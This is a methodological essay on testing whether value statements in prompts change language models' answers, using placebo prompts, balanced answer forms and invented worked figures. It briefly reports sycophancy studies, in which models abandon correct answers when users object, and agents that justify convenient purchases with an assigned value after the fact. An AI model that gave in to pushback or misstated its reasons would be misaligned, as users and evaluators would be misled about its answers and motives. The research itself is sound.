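In Llama 3 8B, the gap fell to 14 and 4 points with two other pairs of meaningless labels. Labels that directly described the difference between the groups gave gaps from −4 to 14 points. The model was therefore responding mainly to the words "free" and "paid", though the explanation may also have had a smaller effect.

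Meaningless labels made the gap much wider for Mistral Large 3. The last row suggests a simple explanation for this result, which the replication describes as puzzling. The original words alone favoured the "paid" group by 32 points, and the explanation with meaningless labels favoured the other group by 44. If the two effects add, the original prompt should give a gap of 12 points, which is close to the observed 8. The same sum for Llama 3.1 70B predicts 4 points instead of the observed 16, but with only 50 replies per group the difference could easily be chance. A small gap in the original test may therefore result from two large effects in opposite directions.

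Meaningless labels can also affect the answers, so a tester should swap them and average the results. The tester can also replace the name of the assigned value with an invented word and define it: "You value dax above convenience. Dax means avoiding unnecessary spending." If compliance stays high, the model is responding to the stated meaning and not only to associations with the word "thrift". The definition makes the prompt longer, so the version that uses "thrift" should include one too.

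### Items the value should not affect

A placebo item keeps the value statement but asks a question the value has no bearing on. If telling the model to value thrift also changes whether it would hold a meeting in the blue room or the green one, the statement has an effect unrelated to thrift. That effect could also account for part of the laptop result.

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* tested for such side effects by changing a simulated user's attitude to risk and asking whether the user would choose a vivid tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one. Other items paired attitudes to time with choices of sound or screen layout. The prompt either left the second preference unstated, gave it a direction (such as a strong liking for muted colours), or stated that the user had no such preference.

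When the prompt doesn't state a colour preference, a change in the answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the model may have learned that people who like risk also tend to like vivid colours. Stating explicitly that the user is neutral between the colours rules out this inference. The user may still choose one colour more often than the other, but the rate shouldn't change when only the attitude to risk does.

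The researchers counted an item as affected if its choice rate shifted by more than 15 percentage points. They measured the shift separately for each option order and set of labels before averaging, so that opposite shifts couldn't cancel. The main results come from five open-weight models on 477 simulated situations and, with one model replaced, on 160 separately written items:

| What the prompt stated about the second preference | Situations affected | Separate items affected |
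|---|---|---|
| A direction | 0% to 3.6% | 0% to 0.3% |
| No preference | 37.7% to 76.3% | 51% to 81% |

The researchers call the difference between the two rows the neutrality gap. In 1,237 of the 1,240 cases where the unstated and neutral prompts both produced a large shift in a simulated situation, the shifts were in the same direction, so the neutral statement had evidently failed to remove an existing association. The size of the problem depended on the items. When the colours were a red and a blue of equal saturation, two models were almost unaffected, while two others still shifted on more than four-fifths of the items.

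These shifts can distort the measured effect of the intended attribute. In another experiment, a simulated investor chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. The prompt stated that the investor had no colour preference and that the colours of the funds' brochures were random. Changing the investor's attitude to risk shifted the choice of fund by 95 percentage points when the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, but by only 69.5 points when it had the muted one. The 25.5-point difference is an average over five models; three had large differences and two had almost none.

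Swapping the colours and averaging didn't fully solve the problem. In four models, the balanced effect was less than 90% of the effect without colours. A ceiling probably contributed, because an effect of 95 points can shrink much more when the colours don't help than it can grow when they do.

Asking the model about preferences can't replace a placebo item, because two of the models with large differences still correctly reported at least 97% of the time that the investor had no colour preference. When the researchers blocked the part of the computation in which the options draw on the risk statement, the unwanted shifts fell by 72% to 88%, but the intended response to risk almost disappeared as well. Both effects apparently depend on much of the same computation, which may be why instructions to keep other preferences fixed didn't reliably help.

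A placebo item for the laptop test must be able to reveal the suspected artefact. "Is 17 a prime number?" would be useless, because a model that answers "yes" almost every time can hardly say it more often. A better item has the same answer words and order as the laptop item, and a similar answer rate when the value is left out. The blue and green meeting rooms could work if the item says that both are free and equally suitable. If the prompt adds that the person strongly prefers blue, the item is no longer informative, because that preference settles the answer whatever else the prompt contains.

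The tester also needs the laptop item, or another item about thrift, in the same comparison, because a model unaffected by the value statement would pass every placebo item. In the phone-case study, the risk statement still affected the models' answers to questions about risk, so the neutral statement had not simply weakened the persona.

### When the placebo has an effect of its own

One objection to placebo prompts is that no text is truly inert. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to give up a correct answer when a user objects. They tested whether asking for a concise reply changes how often models give in. Since the request also makes the message longer, they added a control with a filler sentence of nearly the same length: "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening."

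| Sentence added to the objection | Qwen2.5-3B gives in | Qwen3-4B gives in | Llama-3.1-8B gives in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 5.0% | 59.5% |
| Filler | 44.5% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Request for a concise reply | 37.0% | 0.7% | 68.2% |

The filler hardly affected the two Qwen models, but Llama gave in 10.5 points more often with it. Compared with no added sentence, the request for a concise reply seems to make Llama 8.7 points more sycophantic. But compared with the filler, it makes Llama 1.8 points less sycophantic, a difference that could easily be chance.

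The filler contains no instruction, but it does indicate that the user has returned to the question, which might make the objection seem more considered. On questions with free-form answers, the same sentence barely changed how often Llama adopted the user's answer (35.1% without it and 35.5% with it). A placebo that has no effect in one format may therefore have one in another, so a tester has to check it in the format of the actual test.

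Comparing a value with an active placebo still shows how much the value adds to that placebo, as long as neither rate is near a floor or ceiling. The difference is misleading if the tester presents it as the value's effect against a neutral background. In the role-playing study, the GPT-written facts moved Qwen's protection gap by −2.24. Subtracting that shift would give the right biography an effect of 3.42, almost three times its effect compared with no added text.

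A tester can guard against this by requiring the value to pass two comparisons. İşcan (2026) used such a rule in *Form, Not Content?* to test whether information about their errors helps small models repair faulty code. The information had to produce better results than no intervention, and then better results than a placebo with the same layout. In a value test, the first comparison rules out a value that has no effect but looks effective because the placebo reduces compliance. The second rules out a value that works no better than other text of the same form.

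Using at least two placebos with different likely side effects also helps, such as a sentence about ocean currents and an irrelevant value. The tester should report the rate under each placebo and with no added text. If the content effect is similar against both placebos, the placebos' own effects probably matter little. If it ranges from 5 to 30 points depending on the placebo, that dependence is the main finding, and a single average would hide it.

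Correcting for placebo items makes the estimate less precise. The tester would measure the value's effect on the laptop item and on the meeting-room item, each compared with a placebo prompt, and subtract the second effect from the first. If both effects have a standard error of 5 points and their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 7.1. *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes this doubling of the variance as a poor trade-off when the placebo effect is indistinguishable from zero. It recommends a partial adjustment, whose size researchers can estimate from the data if they have several replications.

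For example, with ten pairs of thrift and placebo items, the tester could check whether thrift items show larger effects when their paired placebo items do. If they don't, there is little reason to subtract the full placebo effect. Comparing the value prompt with a placebo prompt on the laptop item alone avoids this drawback of subtraction, because it involves only two rates, just like the comparison with no text.

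### When the placebo does as well as the value

Suppose compliance is 70% under the thrift statement and 70% under the placebo. The model may have ignored the value, but there are at least three other explanations. The test may be too imprecise to detect a difference, both rates may be close to a ceiling, or the placebo may share some of the content that gives the thrift statement its effect.

İşcan's results illustrate the first problem. On 40 difficult programming cases, models solved 10 with information about their errors and 12 with the placebo. If the two sets of results were independent, a 95% interval for the difference would run from about 25 percentage points worse with the information to about 15 points better. İşcan therefore warns that the results are not evidence that the two conditions are equivalent. But the two-comparison rule attributes an improvement to form whenever the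 content passes the first comparison and fails the second. That conclusion is too strong if the second comparison is this imprecise.

To support a claim of no difference, the tester should use an equivalence test. The tester chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. Gupta and colleagues set a margin of 4.5 percentage points before testing whether moving a format instruction affected Qwen3-4B's free-form answers. The estimated effect was 0.7 points, and the test ruled out effects beyond the margin. On multiple-choice questions, the estimated effect for the same model was −7.8 points, but it wasn't statistically significant. The sample was too small to distinguish a real effect from none, so they left that result unresolved.

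A significant effect for the value statement and a non-significant one for the placebo do not show that the two effects differ. The thrift statement could raise compliance by a significant 12 points over no text and the placebo by a non-significant 7, yet the 5-point difference between them might be well within chance variation. The tester has to test that difference directly. With several paraphrases of the value statement, the tester can pair each one with a placebo in the same style and use the sign-flip test described earlier.

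A dispute over whether language models raise scientists' output shows how a placebo can be contaminated. Critics argued that the apparent rise in output after adoption could come from how the original study dated adoption. They showed that marking papers at random, as if a detector had flagged them, produced a similar pattern. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that authors with more papers are more likely to receive a random mark. If adopting the tools increases output, random marks would therefore tend to pick out real adopters and the months in which they adopted, and the placebo would reproduce part of the real effect. Actual adopters were over-represented among the randomly marked authors by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.5.

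Kusumegi and colleagues also matched the placebo's strength to the treatment's by making the random marks as frequent as the detector's flags. The apparent rise in output was still larger for the flagged authors, by 0.119 on a logarithmic scale, or about 13%. They were defending their own result and don't claim that it proves causation, but their argument applies to any placebo that shares a cause or an ingredient with the treatment.

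"You are a careful office manager" is a contaminated placebo for thrift, since careful managers save money. If it raises compliance as much as the thrift statement does, the model may be responding to thrift in both cases. The tester can check by adding a placebo without that association and by looking at other items. A model that has inferred thrift from the manager's role should also choose a slower, cheaper train, while one that just answers "yes" more often should not show that preference once the forms are balanced. The prompts should also be similar in strength, so a 500-word biography is a poor placebo for a five-word value statement.

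Testers can be tempted to choose the placebo that gives the result they want. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang note that researchers have an incentive to report only placebo tests that find nothing, a practice they call "reverse p-hacking". In a value test, someone who wants to show obedience could try ten placebos and report the one with the lowest compliance rate, while someone who wants to show that the value had no effect could report the one with the highest. The tester should therefore write down the placebo prompts, the placebo items and the equivalence margin before collecting any answers, and report the results for every placebo.

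## A complete test worked through with numbers

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the statement "You value thrift above convenience" makes a model more likely to keep laptops that still work. The tester puts the statement in the system message and asks the laptop question in four forms, pairing each of the question's two directions with each order of "yes" and "no". The tester also runs the same four forms with no system message, with a placebo ("You value punctuality above spontaneity") and with the opposite value ("You value convenience above thrift").

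All the laptop figures in this section are invented. Each rate in the table comes from 200 answers, 25 for each of eight wordings of the prompt. Every rate is the percentage of thrifty answers, even where the prompt assigns convenience.

| Condition | Keep, "yes" last | Keep, "yes" first | Replace, "yes" last | Replace, "yes" first | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 65 | 55 | 35 | 45 | 50 |
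| Placebo | 78 | 62 | 30 | 46 | 54 |
| Thrift assigned | 92 | 72 | 32 | 52 | 62 |
| Convenience assigned | 76 | 56 | 16 | 36 | 46 |

### From 27 points to 8

A tester who ran only the keep question with "yes" last would report 92% obedience, 27 points above the rate with no text. On the same form, assigning the opposite value, convenience, raises thrifty answers from 65% to 76%, so the model would seem to defy it. On the replace question with "yes" last, assigning thrift seems to make the model slightly less thrifty, as thrifty answers fall from 35% to 32%.

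The additive model explains these results. With thrift assigned, the keep forms average 82% and the replace forms 42%. Half the gap is the word pull, 20 points towards "yes". The two forms with the thrifty answer in last place average 72%, and the two with it in first place average 52%, so the position pull is 10 points towards the last answer. (In the additive model's notation, P is −10, because P is positive for a pull towards the first answer.) The same calculation for each condition gives:

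| Condition | Stance | Pull towards "yes" | Pull towards the last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Placebo | 54 | 16 | 8 |
| Thrift assigned | 62 | 20 | 10 |
| Convenience assigned | 46 | 20 | 10 |

Adding up each row gives the rate on the keep question with "yes" last: 62 + 20 + 10 = 92 with thrift assigned, and 50 + 10 + 5 = 65 with no text. Of the 27-point difference, 12 points come from stance, 10 from word pull and 5 from position pull. More than half of the apparent obedience therefore comes from the statement strengthening the word and position pulls, which have nothing to do with thrift.

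The placebo, a statement about punctuality, also raises the stance, from 50% to 54%. Subtracting those 4 points from the 12 leaves a content effect of 8 points.

Running a single form is unsafe even with a placebo. The difference between thrift and the placebo is 14, 10, 2 or 6 points, depending on the form, and only the average is 8. The tester also can't work out a discount from this model and apply it to another model's single-form score. Huang concludes that no fixed discount would work, because the mix of pulls differs between models.

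*FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated financial agents, shows that a placebo can also lower a score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received its assigned mandate either only at the start, at the start and again at every step, or at the start with irrelevant regulatory boilerplate at every step as a placebo. Its language fitted the intended persona with a score of 66.5% when the mandate came only at the start, 62.7% with the boilerplate and 87.3% with the repeated mandate. Repeating the mandate added 20.8 points over giving it once, but 24.6 points over the placebo.

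### Checking the 8 points against the opposite value

When assigned convenience, the model gives 46% thrifty answers, 8 points below the placebo, so it moves equally far in each direction. The two value statements also produce the same pulls, so thrift gives exactly 16 points more than convenience on every form, and half of that difference equals the 8-point shift from the placebo.

If the placebo rate had been 46%, all 16 points would have come from thrift. The tester should also avoid pooling the two values, because their average of 54% thrifty answers equals the placebo rate and a pooled analysis would find no effect.

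The perfect symmetry depends partly on measuring in percentage points. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, gives a simulated example in which two causes seem to interact until the analyst takes the logarithm of the outcome. In the laptop figures, the pulls add in percentage points but seem to interact in log-odds. With thrift assigned, the forms with "yes" first and those with "yes" last both average 62%, but their average log-odds are 0.51 and 0.84. The content effect in log-odds is 0.49 for thrift and 0.40 for convenience, so both values still work in the expected direction but no longer by the same amount. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

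### The eight wordings

The tester paired each wording of the thrift prompt with a placebo in the same style. Averaged over the four forms, the differences between thrift and placebo were 14, 11, 3, 9, −2, 12, 7 and 10 points, with a mean of 8. A tester who used only one wording could have reported an effect as large as 14 points or a small effect in the wrong direction.

The sign-flip test calculates how often an average this large would occur if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Eight differences have 256 combinations of signs. An average of 8 requires a total of 64, and the total is 68 if every difference is positive. Making one difference negative lowers the total by twice its size, so making the 2 negative gives 64, but making the 3 negative gives 62, which is too low. Only two combinations therefore total at least 64, and the same two with every sign reversed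 total −64 or less. The two-sided p-value is 4/256, or about 0.016.

According to *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026), which traces the test to Fisher's 1935 work, the test requires only that reversing the signs of any of the differences would give an equally likely set of results if the value had no effect. The differences don't have to be independent.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, lists every combination for up to 20 differences. For a set of 36, it draws 100,000 random combinations and counts the observed one among them. It also repeats each test using the ranks of the differences instead of their sizes. The rank version also gives 4/256 for the laptop figures.

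The −2 is not good evidence that the fifth wording backfires. Each difference is between two rates based on 100 answers each, so sampling alone would give the differences a standard deviation of about 6 points. Their actual standard deviation is about 5. The 95% interval for the average effect, calculated from the eight differences, is roughly 4 to 12 points.

The placebo's 4-point rise over no text has an interval of about −1 to 9, counting only sampling error. The tester can be fairly confident that thrift does more than the placebo, but not that the placebo has any effect.

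The result also applies only to the model tested. When Helm and Priebe compared interest in sneakers and boots, a Mistral model and a Qwen model, both with 8 billion parameters, showed effects in opposite directions.

### What the four forms cannot separate

The four forms don't show how much of the 20-point word pull is verdict attachment. A tester who wants to predict answers in another format needs to know this, which requires running the eight forms with neutral letters.

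The tester also can't assume that the pull would be the same in another language. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), which calculates the word pull the same way, found that plain questions produced a pull towards "no" in every combination of model and language, averaging 11 points. More than half the variation in the pull was specific to particular pairings of model and language. The paper also measured a preference for whichever option contains the term named in the question. Reversing the order of the options does not remove this preference.

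Every value statement in the example was in the system message, so the 8 points apply only to that placement. To test other placements, the tester needs to add Ni's other two slots, at the top of the user message and after the options, and move the placebo along with the value. Position within a message can matter too. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated agents one-sentence behavioural rules in a game about contributing to a public good. Moving a rule within an agent's profile could change its effect, and different wordings of a rule about disliking inequality could push the outcome in opposite directions.

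The four rates also don't show whether the pulls act weakly on every call or completely determine some calls, as in a partial position lock. Suppose that, with thrift assigned, the model says "yes" regardless of content on 40% of calls and picks the last answer regardless of content on another 20%. On the remaining 40%, it responds to the content and gives the thrifty answer 80% of the time, which contributes 32 points to every form. The rates are then:

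- keep, "yes" last: 32 + 40 + 20 = 92%
- keep, "yes" first: 32 + 40 = 72%
- replace, "yes" last: 32%
- replace, "yes" first: 32 + 20 = 52%

These are the rates in the first table. By the same calculation, the model would respond to content on 52% of placebo calls and give the thrifty answer on about 58% of those. The effect of thrift among calls where the model responds to content would then be about 22 points instead of 8.

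A free-text arm could help decide between these explanations. If the model is locked on some calls and free text removes the lock, the effect should rise towards 22 points. If the pulls act weakly on every call, the effect should stay near 8 points. The comparison is imperfect because answering in free text may also change how the model approaches the question.

### Other results and how to read them

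The same design could have produced quite different results. These examples are also invented:

| Result | Example | Reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value does no better than the placebo | 54% thrifty answers under both | The test detects no content effect | Run an equivalence test and a positive control |
| The effect reverses with the direction of the question | Thrift minus placebo is +14 on both keep forms and −14 on both replace forms | The statement makes "yes" more common, not thrift | Use neutral letters, and check that the two questions are true opposites |
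| The effect appears in one placement only | 8 points in the system message, 0 after the options | The finding applies only to the system message | Test the difference between the placements directly |
| The rates are at the ceiling | 98% with no text, 99% with thrift assigned | The item cannot show whether the value matters | Write a harder choice |

The difference between thrift and the placebo has a sampling standard error of about 2.2 points, so a tie would still be compatible with an effect of up to about 4 points in either direction.

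Comparing placements takes more data. The difference between two content effects has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the test could probably distinguish an effect of 8 points from one of 0, but not from one of 4. An effect found in one slot is also weak evidence of which slot would work best in another model, as Eliav's results with long lists of rules showed.

When a model almost always answers "yes", extra calls barely help. In Helm and Priebe's study, a small Qwen model said "yes" about 97% of the time, and the test almost never detected a difference between sneakers and boots for that model, even with 5,000 answers per message. Ordinary quality checks may not reveal the problem either. Kang's pilot passed every check planned in advance, although nearly all the answers were close to deterministic.

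It is best to check for a ceiling before the test. Liu, Shang and colleagues adjust their simulations until the outcome can move in both directions. They try candidate rules only after that, so they can't choose a setup because it favours a particular rule. For the laptop item, the tester could run each of the four forms 20 times with no text, which takes 80 calls in total. If nearly all the answers are thrifty, the tester can make the laptops slower and try again before collecting any answers with the value.

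### A minimal and a full design

The smallest design worth running has two conditions (thrift and a placebo), four forms and eight wordings, which makes 64 prompts. Ten draws from each prompt take 640 calls. This design has a good chance of detecting a content effect of about 12 points or more, provided the wordings don't differ much in their real effects. Detecting an effect of 8 points takes about 25 draws per prompt, or 1,600 calls. If the budget doesn't cover 640 calls, the tester should cut draws before wordings.

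The full design adds the arms that the four forms lack:

| Arm | Conditions | Forms | Prompts, with eight wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | No text, two placebos, thrift, convenience | 4 | 160 |
| Neutral letters | Thrift, placebo | 8 | 128 |
| Two further placements | Thrift, placebo | 4 in each placement | 128 |
| Free text | Thrift, placebo | 2, with either "keep" or "replace" mentioned first | 32 |
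| Placebo item about meeting rooms | Thrift, placebo | 4 | 64 |
| Total | | | 512 |

At 25 draws per prompt, this takes 12,800 calls, plus 800 for a judge model to classify the free-text answers. The worked example falls between the two designs, with 128 prompts and 3,200 calls.

Using separate arms takes far fewer prompts than crossing all the factors. Crossing all five conditions, the four yes/no forms, the eight letter forms and the three placements would take 1,248 prompts, even without the free-text arm or the placebo item. However, separate arms can't show whether the effect of the letters depends on the placement.

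### What to report

A general checklist already covers much of what a reader needs. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, list 14 items, each of which won more than two-thirds of the votes in an expert panel. They include the exact model version, the prompts and the settings. None of them asks about control conditions or balanced forms, so a report on a compliance test should contain more:

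- The exact model version, the dates of the calls, and whether they went through an API or another client. Kishore also recommends archiving the raw outputs.
- The temperature, if the tester can set it, the reasoning setting and the number of reasoning tokens the model used.
- The full text of every prompt, including the system message, the placebos and the place of the value statement. The checklist's template, *GUIDE-LLM*, also asks whether researchers changed their prompts in response to interim results.
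- The answer that counts as fitting the value, and when the tester decided this.
- The number of wordings, the number of draws per prompt, and whether each call started a fresh conversation without memory of earlier ones.
- The rate for every form in every condition, alongside the stance and the two pulls.
- The content effect against each placebo, with an interval, the differences for the individual wordings and the p-value.
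- The parsing rule, and the number of refusals and unusable replies in each condition.
- The results of any lock check, including how it treats ties. In Won and colleagues' API test of Claude Opus 4.8, counting one tied item as locked would have raised the lock fraction from 0.39 to 0.44.
- The arms and analyses that the tester planned in advance. Babu and colleagues, for example, state that they preregistered their ocean-currents placebo but not the condition without a system prompt.
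- The code, and any funding or other ties to the companies whose models the tester used.

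## What an artefact-free answer says about behaviour

Suppose the 8-point content effect from the worked example also appears with neutral letters, in every prompt position and in free text. The tester can then be confident that the meaning of "You value thrift above convenience" changes the model's answers to the laptop question. More balancing of the laptop item can't show whether the statement would also lead the model to book cheaper hotels.

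There are at least three ways to read the effect:

| Reading | What the model does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Works out which answer matches the word "thrift" and returns it | It picks the matching answer when the tester asks which one fits the value |
| Role-play | Answers as a person who values thrift would | Its answers to many items add up to a believable thrifty person |
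| Guidance | Becomes thriftier in other tasks | Its choices change, compared with a placebo, in tasks that never mention thrift |

Recognition and role-play lead to different answers on items where saving money is foolish. For example, if the question is "Should the office replace smoke alarms that no longer work?", "no" best matches the word "thrift", but a sensible thrifty person would say "yes". Role-play and guidance overlap, because a model that stays in character while booking hotels will book cheap ones, and someone who only wants cheap hotels needn't care whether the model is playing a part.

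### Picking the matching action and playing the person

*Knowing But Not Doing* compares recognition with role-play directly. The researchers collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote one action for each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers grouped these actions into five questions per post, 15,000 in all, each offering four actions that stood for different values. In one post, a separated mother objects that her son's father is introducing the boy to his new partner without consulting her. Her options include demanding a say in all such plans and proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed.

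Four models answered the questions under two instructions. The first named a value and asked for the action that best fitted it. The second told the model to impersonate someone who strongly held the value. The researchers chose the value at random from the four available, so a model that ignored it, or always answered B, would be right 25% of the time. When asked for the best fit, the models averaged 88.7%. Two experts averaged 91.3% on a sample of 50 questions.

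The models did somewhat worse when told to hold the value than when asked for the best fit. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, 3.9 percentage points on average and 6.6 for achievement. Among questions that a model had got right when asked for the best fit, the drop reached 10%, but this figure exaggerates the effect because it leaves out questions the model got right only when told to hold the value. Suppose a model gets 890 of 1,000 questions right when asked for the best fit and 850 when told to hold the value, with 820 right both times. The overall drop is 4 points, but the drop among the 890 is almost 8%.

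The paper calls the drop "role-play resistance", but it could also be a sign of better role-play, since a parent who values achievement may still put a child's feelings first. The scoring can't distinguish the two because it counts only matches with the assigned value. The drop is also small, so recognition could account for most of the answers under both instructions.

A tester can add a recognition condition to the laptop test by asking which answer fits a person who values thrift above convenience. If the model picks "keep" 97% of the time in that condition, but the content effect is only 8 points, the small effect isn't due to a failure to recognise the thrifty answer.

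### Questionnaire scores and choices

The same study gave ten models a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, then had them answer the Reddit questions with no assigned value. Across the ten values, the correlation between questionnaire scores and choices was only 0.32 for the models, compared with 0.41 for 47 people. This gap is weak evidence of a real difference between models and people, because a correlation of 0.32 across ten points has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.8.

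The weak correlation may also reflect the quality of the options. The models' choices correlated at 0.99 or more with one another, and the models' average correlated at 0.99 with the people's average. Such close agreement suggests that some values came with better advice than others. A model could then rate power low on the questionnaire and still choose a "power" action when it was the most sensible of the four.

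The questionnaire scores were also more sensitive to wording. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) was 9.3%, compared with 1.8% for picking the action that fits a value and 1.7% for impersonating someone who holds it. Some of this difference comes from the prompts. One version of the questionnaire asked about the model's "personality", another asked about its reasoning patterns, and a third stated that the test measured Schwartz's ten values.

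The number of answer options may matter too. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave four small models each prompt ten times. GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every questionnaire item, but never on the standard two-option scenarios. Two of the other models were also less stable on the questionnaire, and Du and colleagues suspect its six answer options are part of the reason.

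The low figures for assigned values describe accuracy over thousands of questions, where changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The answer to a single item could still change if the item were reworded.

### Items that give away what they measure

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied eight open-weight models. They compared each model's questionnaire scores with the probabilities it gave to prewritten replies to 104 real requests for help or advice. Ratings from 681 people had linked the replies to particular values and personality traits. Two questionnaires about values ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between either questionnaire and the reply probabilities was about 0.3.

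Their explanation is that models can recognise what a questionnaire item measures. The models did well when asked whether a questionnaire item measured a given value or trait (0.69 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but very badly when asked the same about the replies (0.09). A model that recognises what an item measures can answer all the items on that trait consistently, and in the socially desirable direction, even if it has no such tendency elsewhere.

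To test this, Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make them less obvious. For example, they replaced "Is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the personality questionnaire, the intended trait explained 49% of the variation in answers before the rewrite and 24% after it. On the values questionnaire, the figure fell from 53% to 43%, which could be chance.

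Transparent items can also lead to stereotyped answers when the prompt assigns a persona. When the models played people of a particular age, sex, education or political leaning, their questionnaire scores mostly shifted in the same direction as real differences between those groups in the European Social Survey. But the shifts were more than three times as large as the human differences, relative to the spread of each profile. The reply probabilities also shifted, but in directions unrelated to the human differences. Song and colleagues conclude that questionnaires overestimate how well models can express a persona's traits.

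This is good evidence against reading questionnaire answers as guidance, but it has limits. The probability of a fixed reply also depends on its length and style, which could mask a real tendency. Even people's own ratings of these replies grouped only weakly by value, with the intended value explaining 8.4% of the variation, against 2.3% by chance. The personas were also demographic, and a prompt that says "you are over 80" leaves much more to infer than one that says "you value thrift".

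The purpose of the laptop item is very easy to guess, since the prompt mentions thrift just before a question about saving money. A less obvious version might describe two suppliers at length, give their prices in passing and ask which one the office should use.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found a similar gap with personas that did name the trait. Telling 12 models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness, but had little or inconsistent effect on whether they changed their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. A persona with strong self-control raised self-rated self-control without reliably changing how many cards the models turned over in a gambling task. None of the models was a reasoning model. The comparison also rests on the debatable assumption that an agreeable character should give way on moral questions.

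### What agents do with an assigned value

The best evidence for guidance comes from agents, models that take actions to carry out tasks. Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, built copies of six shopping, travel, dining and housing websites and gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk or renting a car. Some prompts described a user called Sarah who held a value such as frugality or convenience.

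The values changed how the agents behaved. Agents acting for a frugal Sarah looked for discounts, and those acting for a traditional Sarah searched for family-owned cafés. Agents given no value often took the first option on the screen, so option order matters in shopping as well as in surveys.

Other features of the page often overrode the value. GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps on tasks where some products had discount or bestseller badges and 5.9 on tasks without them, though the tasks themselves also differed. Some agents chose a convenient product and then used the value to justify it. One reasoned that organic milk was innovative. An agent's statement that it chose something out of thrift is therefore weak evidence that thrift guided the choice.

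Frugality is also hard to test here because agents with no assigned value already leaned towards it. Only the prompts with a value or preference introduced Sarah, so the comparison lacks a control that introduces her without either.

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the same items gave different value profiles when posed as multiple-choice questions than as agent tasks. It also tested prompts that told three agents to rank five moral values in an order far from their usual one, and inferred the actual order from the agents' behaviour. On average, only 1.3 of the five values ended up in exactly the right place, while a random order would get one right on average. This score is strict, however. GPT-5.4 moved care from last place to second, but got no credit because the target was first.

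Instructions embedded as "skills" in the software that runs the agent put 3.7 values in the right place. The comparison with prompting favours skills, because Dong and colleagues used the best of three software packages for each agent but ran the prompt only in a basic setup. Still, a weak result from a prompt doesn't show that the model can't act on the value.

Even an effect that extends to new questions may not extend to new prompts. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied seven pairs of small models, each pair being a model before and after further training. They used 181 questions to learn how training had strengthened or weakened the effects of 57 persona attributes. In six pairs, estimating the change separately for each attribute predicted the effects on 45 new questions modestly better than applying one multiplier to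 all of them. Using the pattern of changes from another pair added almost nothing. When the prompt was reworded, patterns learned from the new wording predicted the effects better than rescaled old ones in all six pairs tested. A tester who wants to claim that a value guides a model's behaviour should therefore predict the value's effect on new tasks before running them, and repeat the check for each new model or prompt.

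### Evidence from inside the model

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* examines whether several small and medium-sized open-weight models use the same internal mechanisms to express an assigned value as they do to express values unprompted. The researchers collected replies to real user queries, with and without a system prompt assigning a value, and separated those that expressed the value from those that didn't. They then calculated the average difference in internal activations between the two groups, once for prompted replies and once for unprompted ones, to get a direction for each.

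The two directions partly overlapped. The researchers then added each direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B as it answered a values questionnaire, first whole and then without the part that overlapped with the other. These are the average increases in the target value's score, across five languages:

| Direction added | Fixed answers, six-point scale | Free-form answers, ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
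| Unprompted | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Unprompted, without the overlap | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, without the overlap | 1.62 | 0.52 |

With the overlap removed, the prompted direction kept about 73% of its effect on fixed answers but only half of its effect on free-form ones. So the part found only in prompted values may be especially effective at changing the kind of answer that a compliance test counts.

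That part was closely tied to explicit value words. Network units associated with it tended to respond to terms such as "threat" for security, whereas units specific to unprompted achievement responded to descriptions of effort and setbacks. That part also contained a component common to all ten values. Strengthening this component made models follow unrelated instructions more closely, such as which gender to use in a translation.

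The overlap is evidence that an assigned value does more than trigger matching words. But the study doesn't show how much each part contributes to an ordinary prompted answer. For the laptop item, a researcher could remove the prompted-only part and see how much of the 8-point effect remains.

### When one item is enough

A balanced single-item test with a good placebo is a good measure of whether a model follows an instruction on a particular question. If a company's assistant answers staff questions about whether to keep old equipment, the laptop item is a sample of its work, and it hardly matters whether recognition or role-play produces the answer.

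The defender can add that people's questionnaire answers are also only weakly related to their choices, as the correlation of 0.41 suggests. But a weak link can still be useful if researchers have measured it. Song and colleagues found that the raters' questionnaire scores predicted which replies the raters found closest to their own thinking, but a tester can't assume that the same link exists in a model.

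If the company's agent will buy equipment, the tester should give it purchases to make, with the same value statement and placebo as in the laptop test. The task shouldn't mention thrift, and the order of the products and any discount badges should vary independently of price. Placebo items, such as a choice between two equally priced colours, are also useful.
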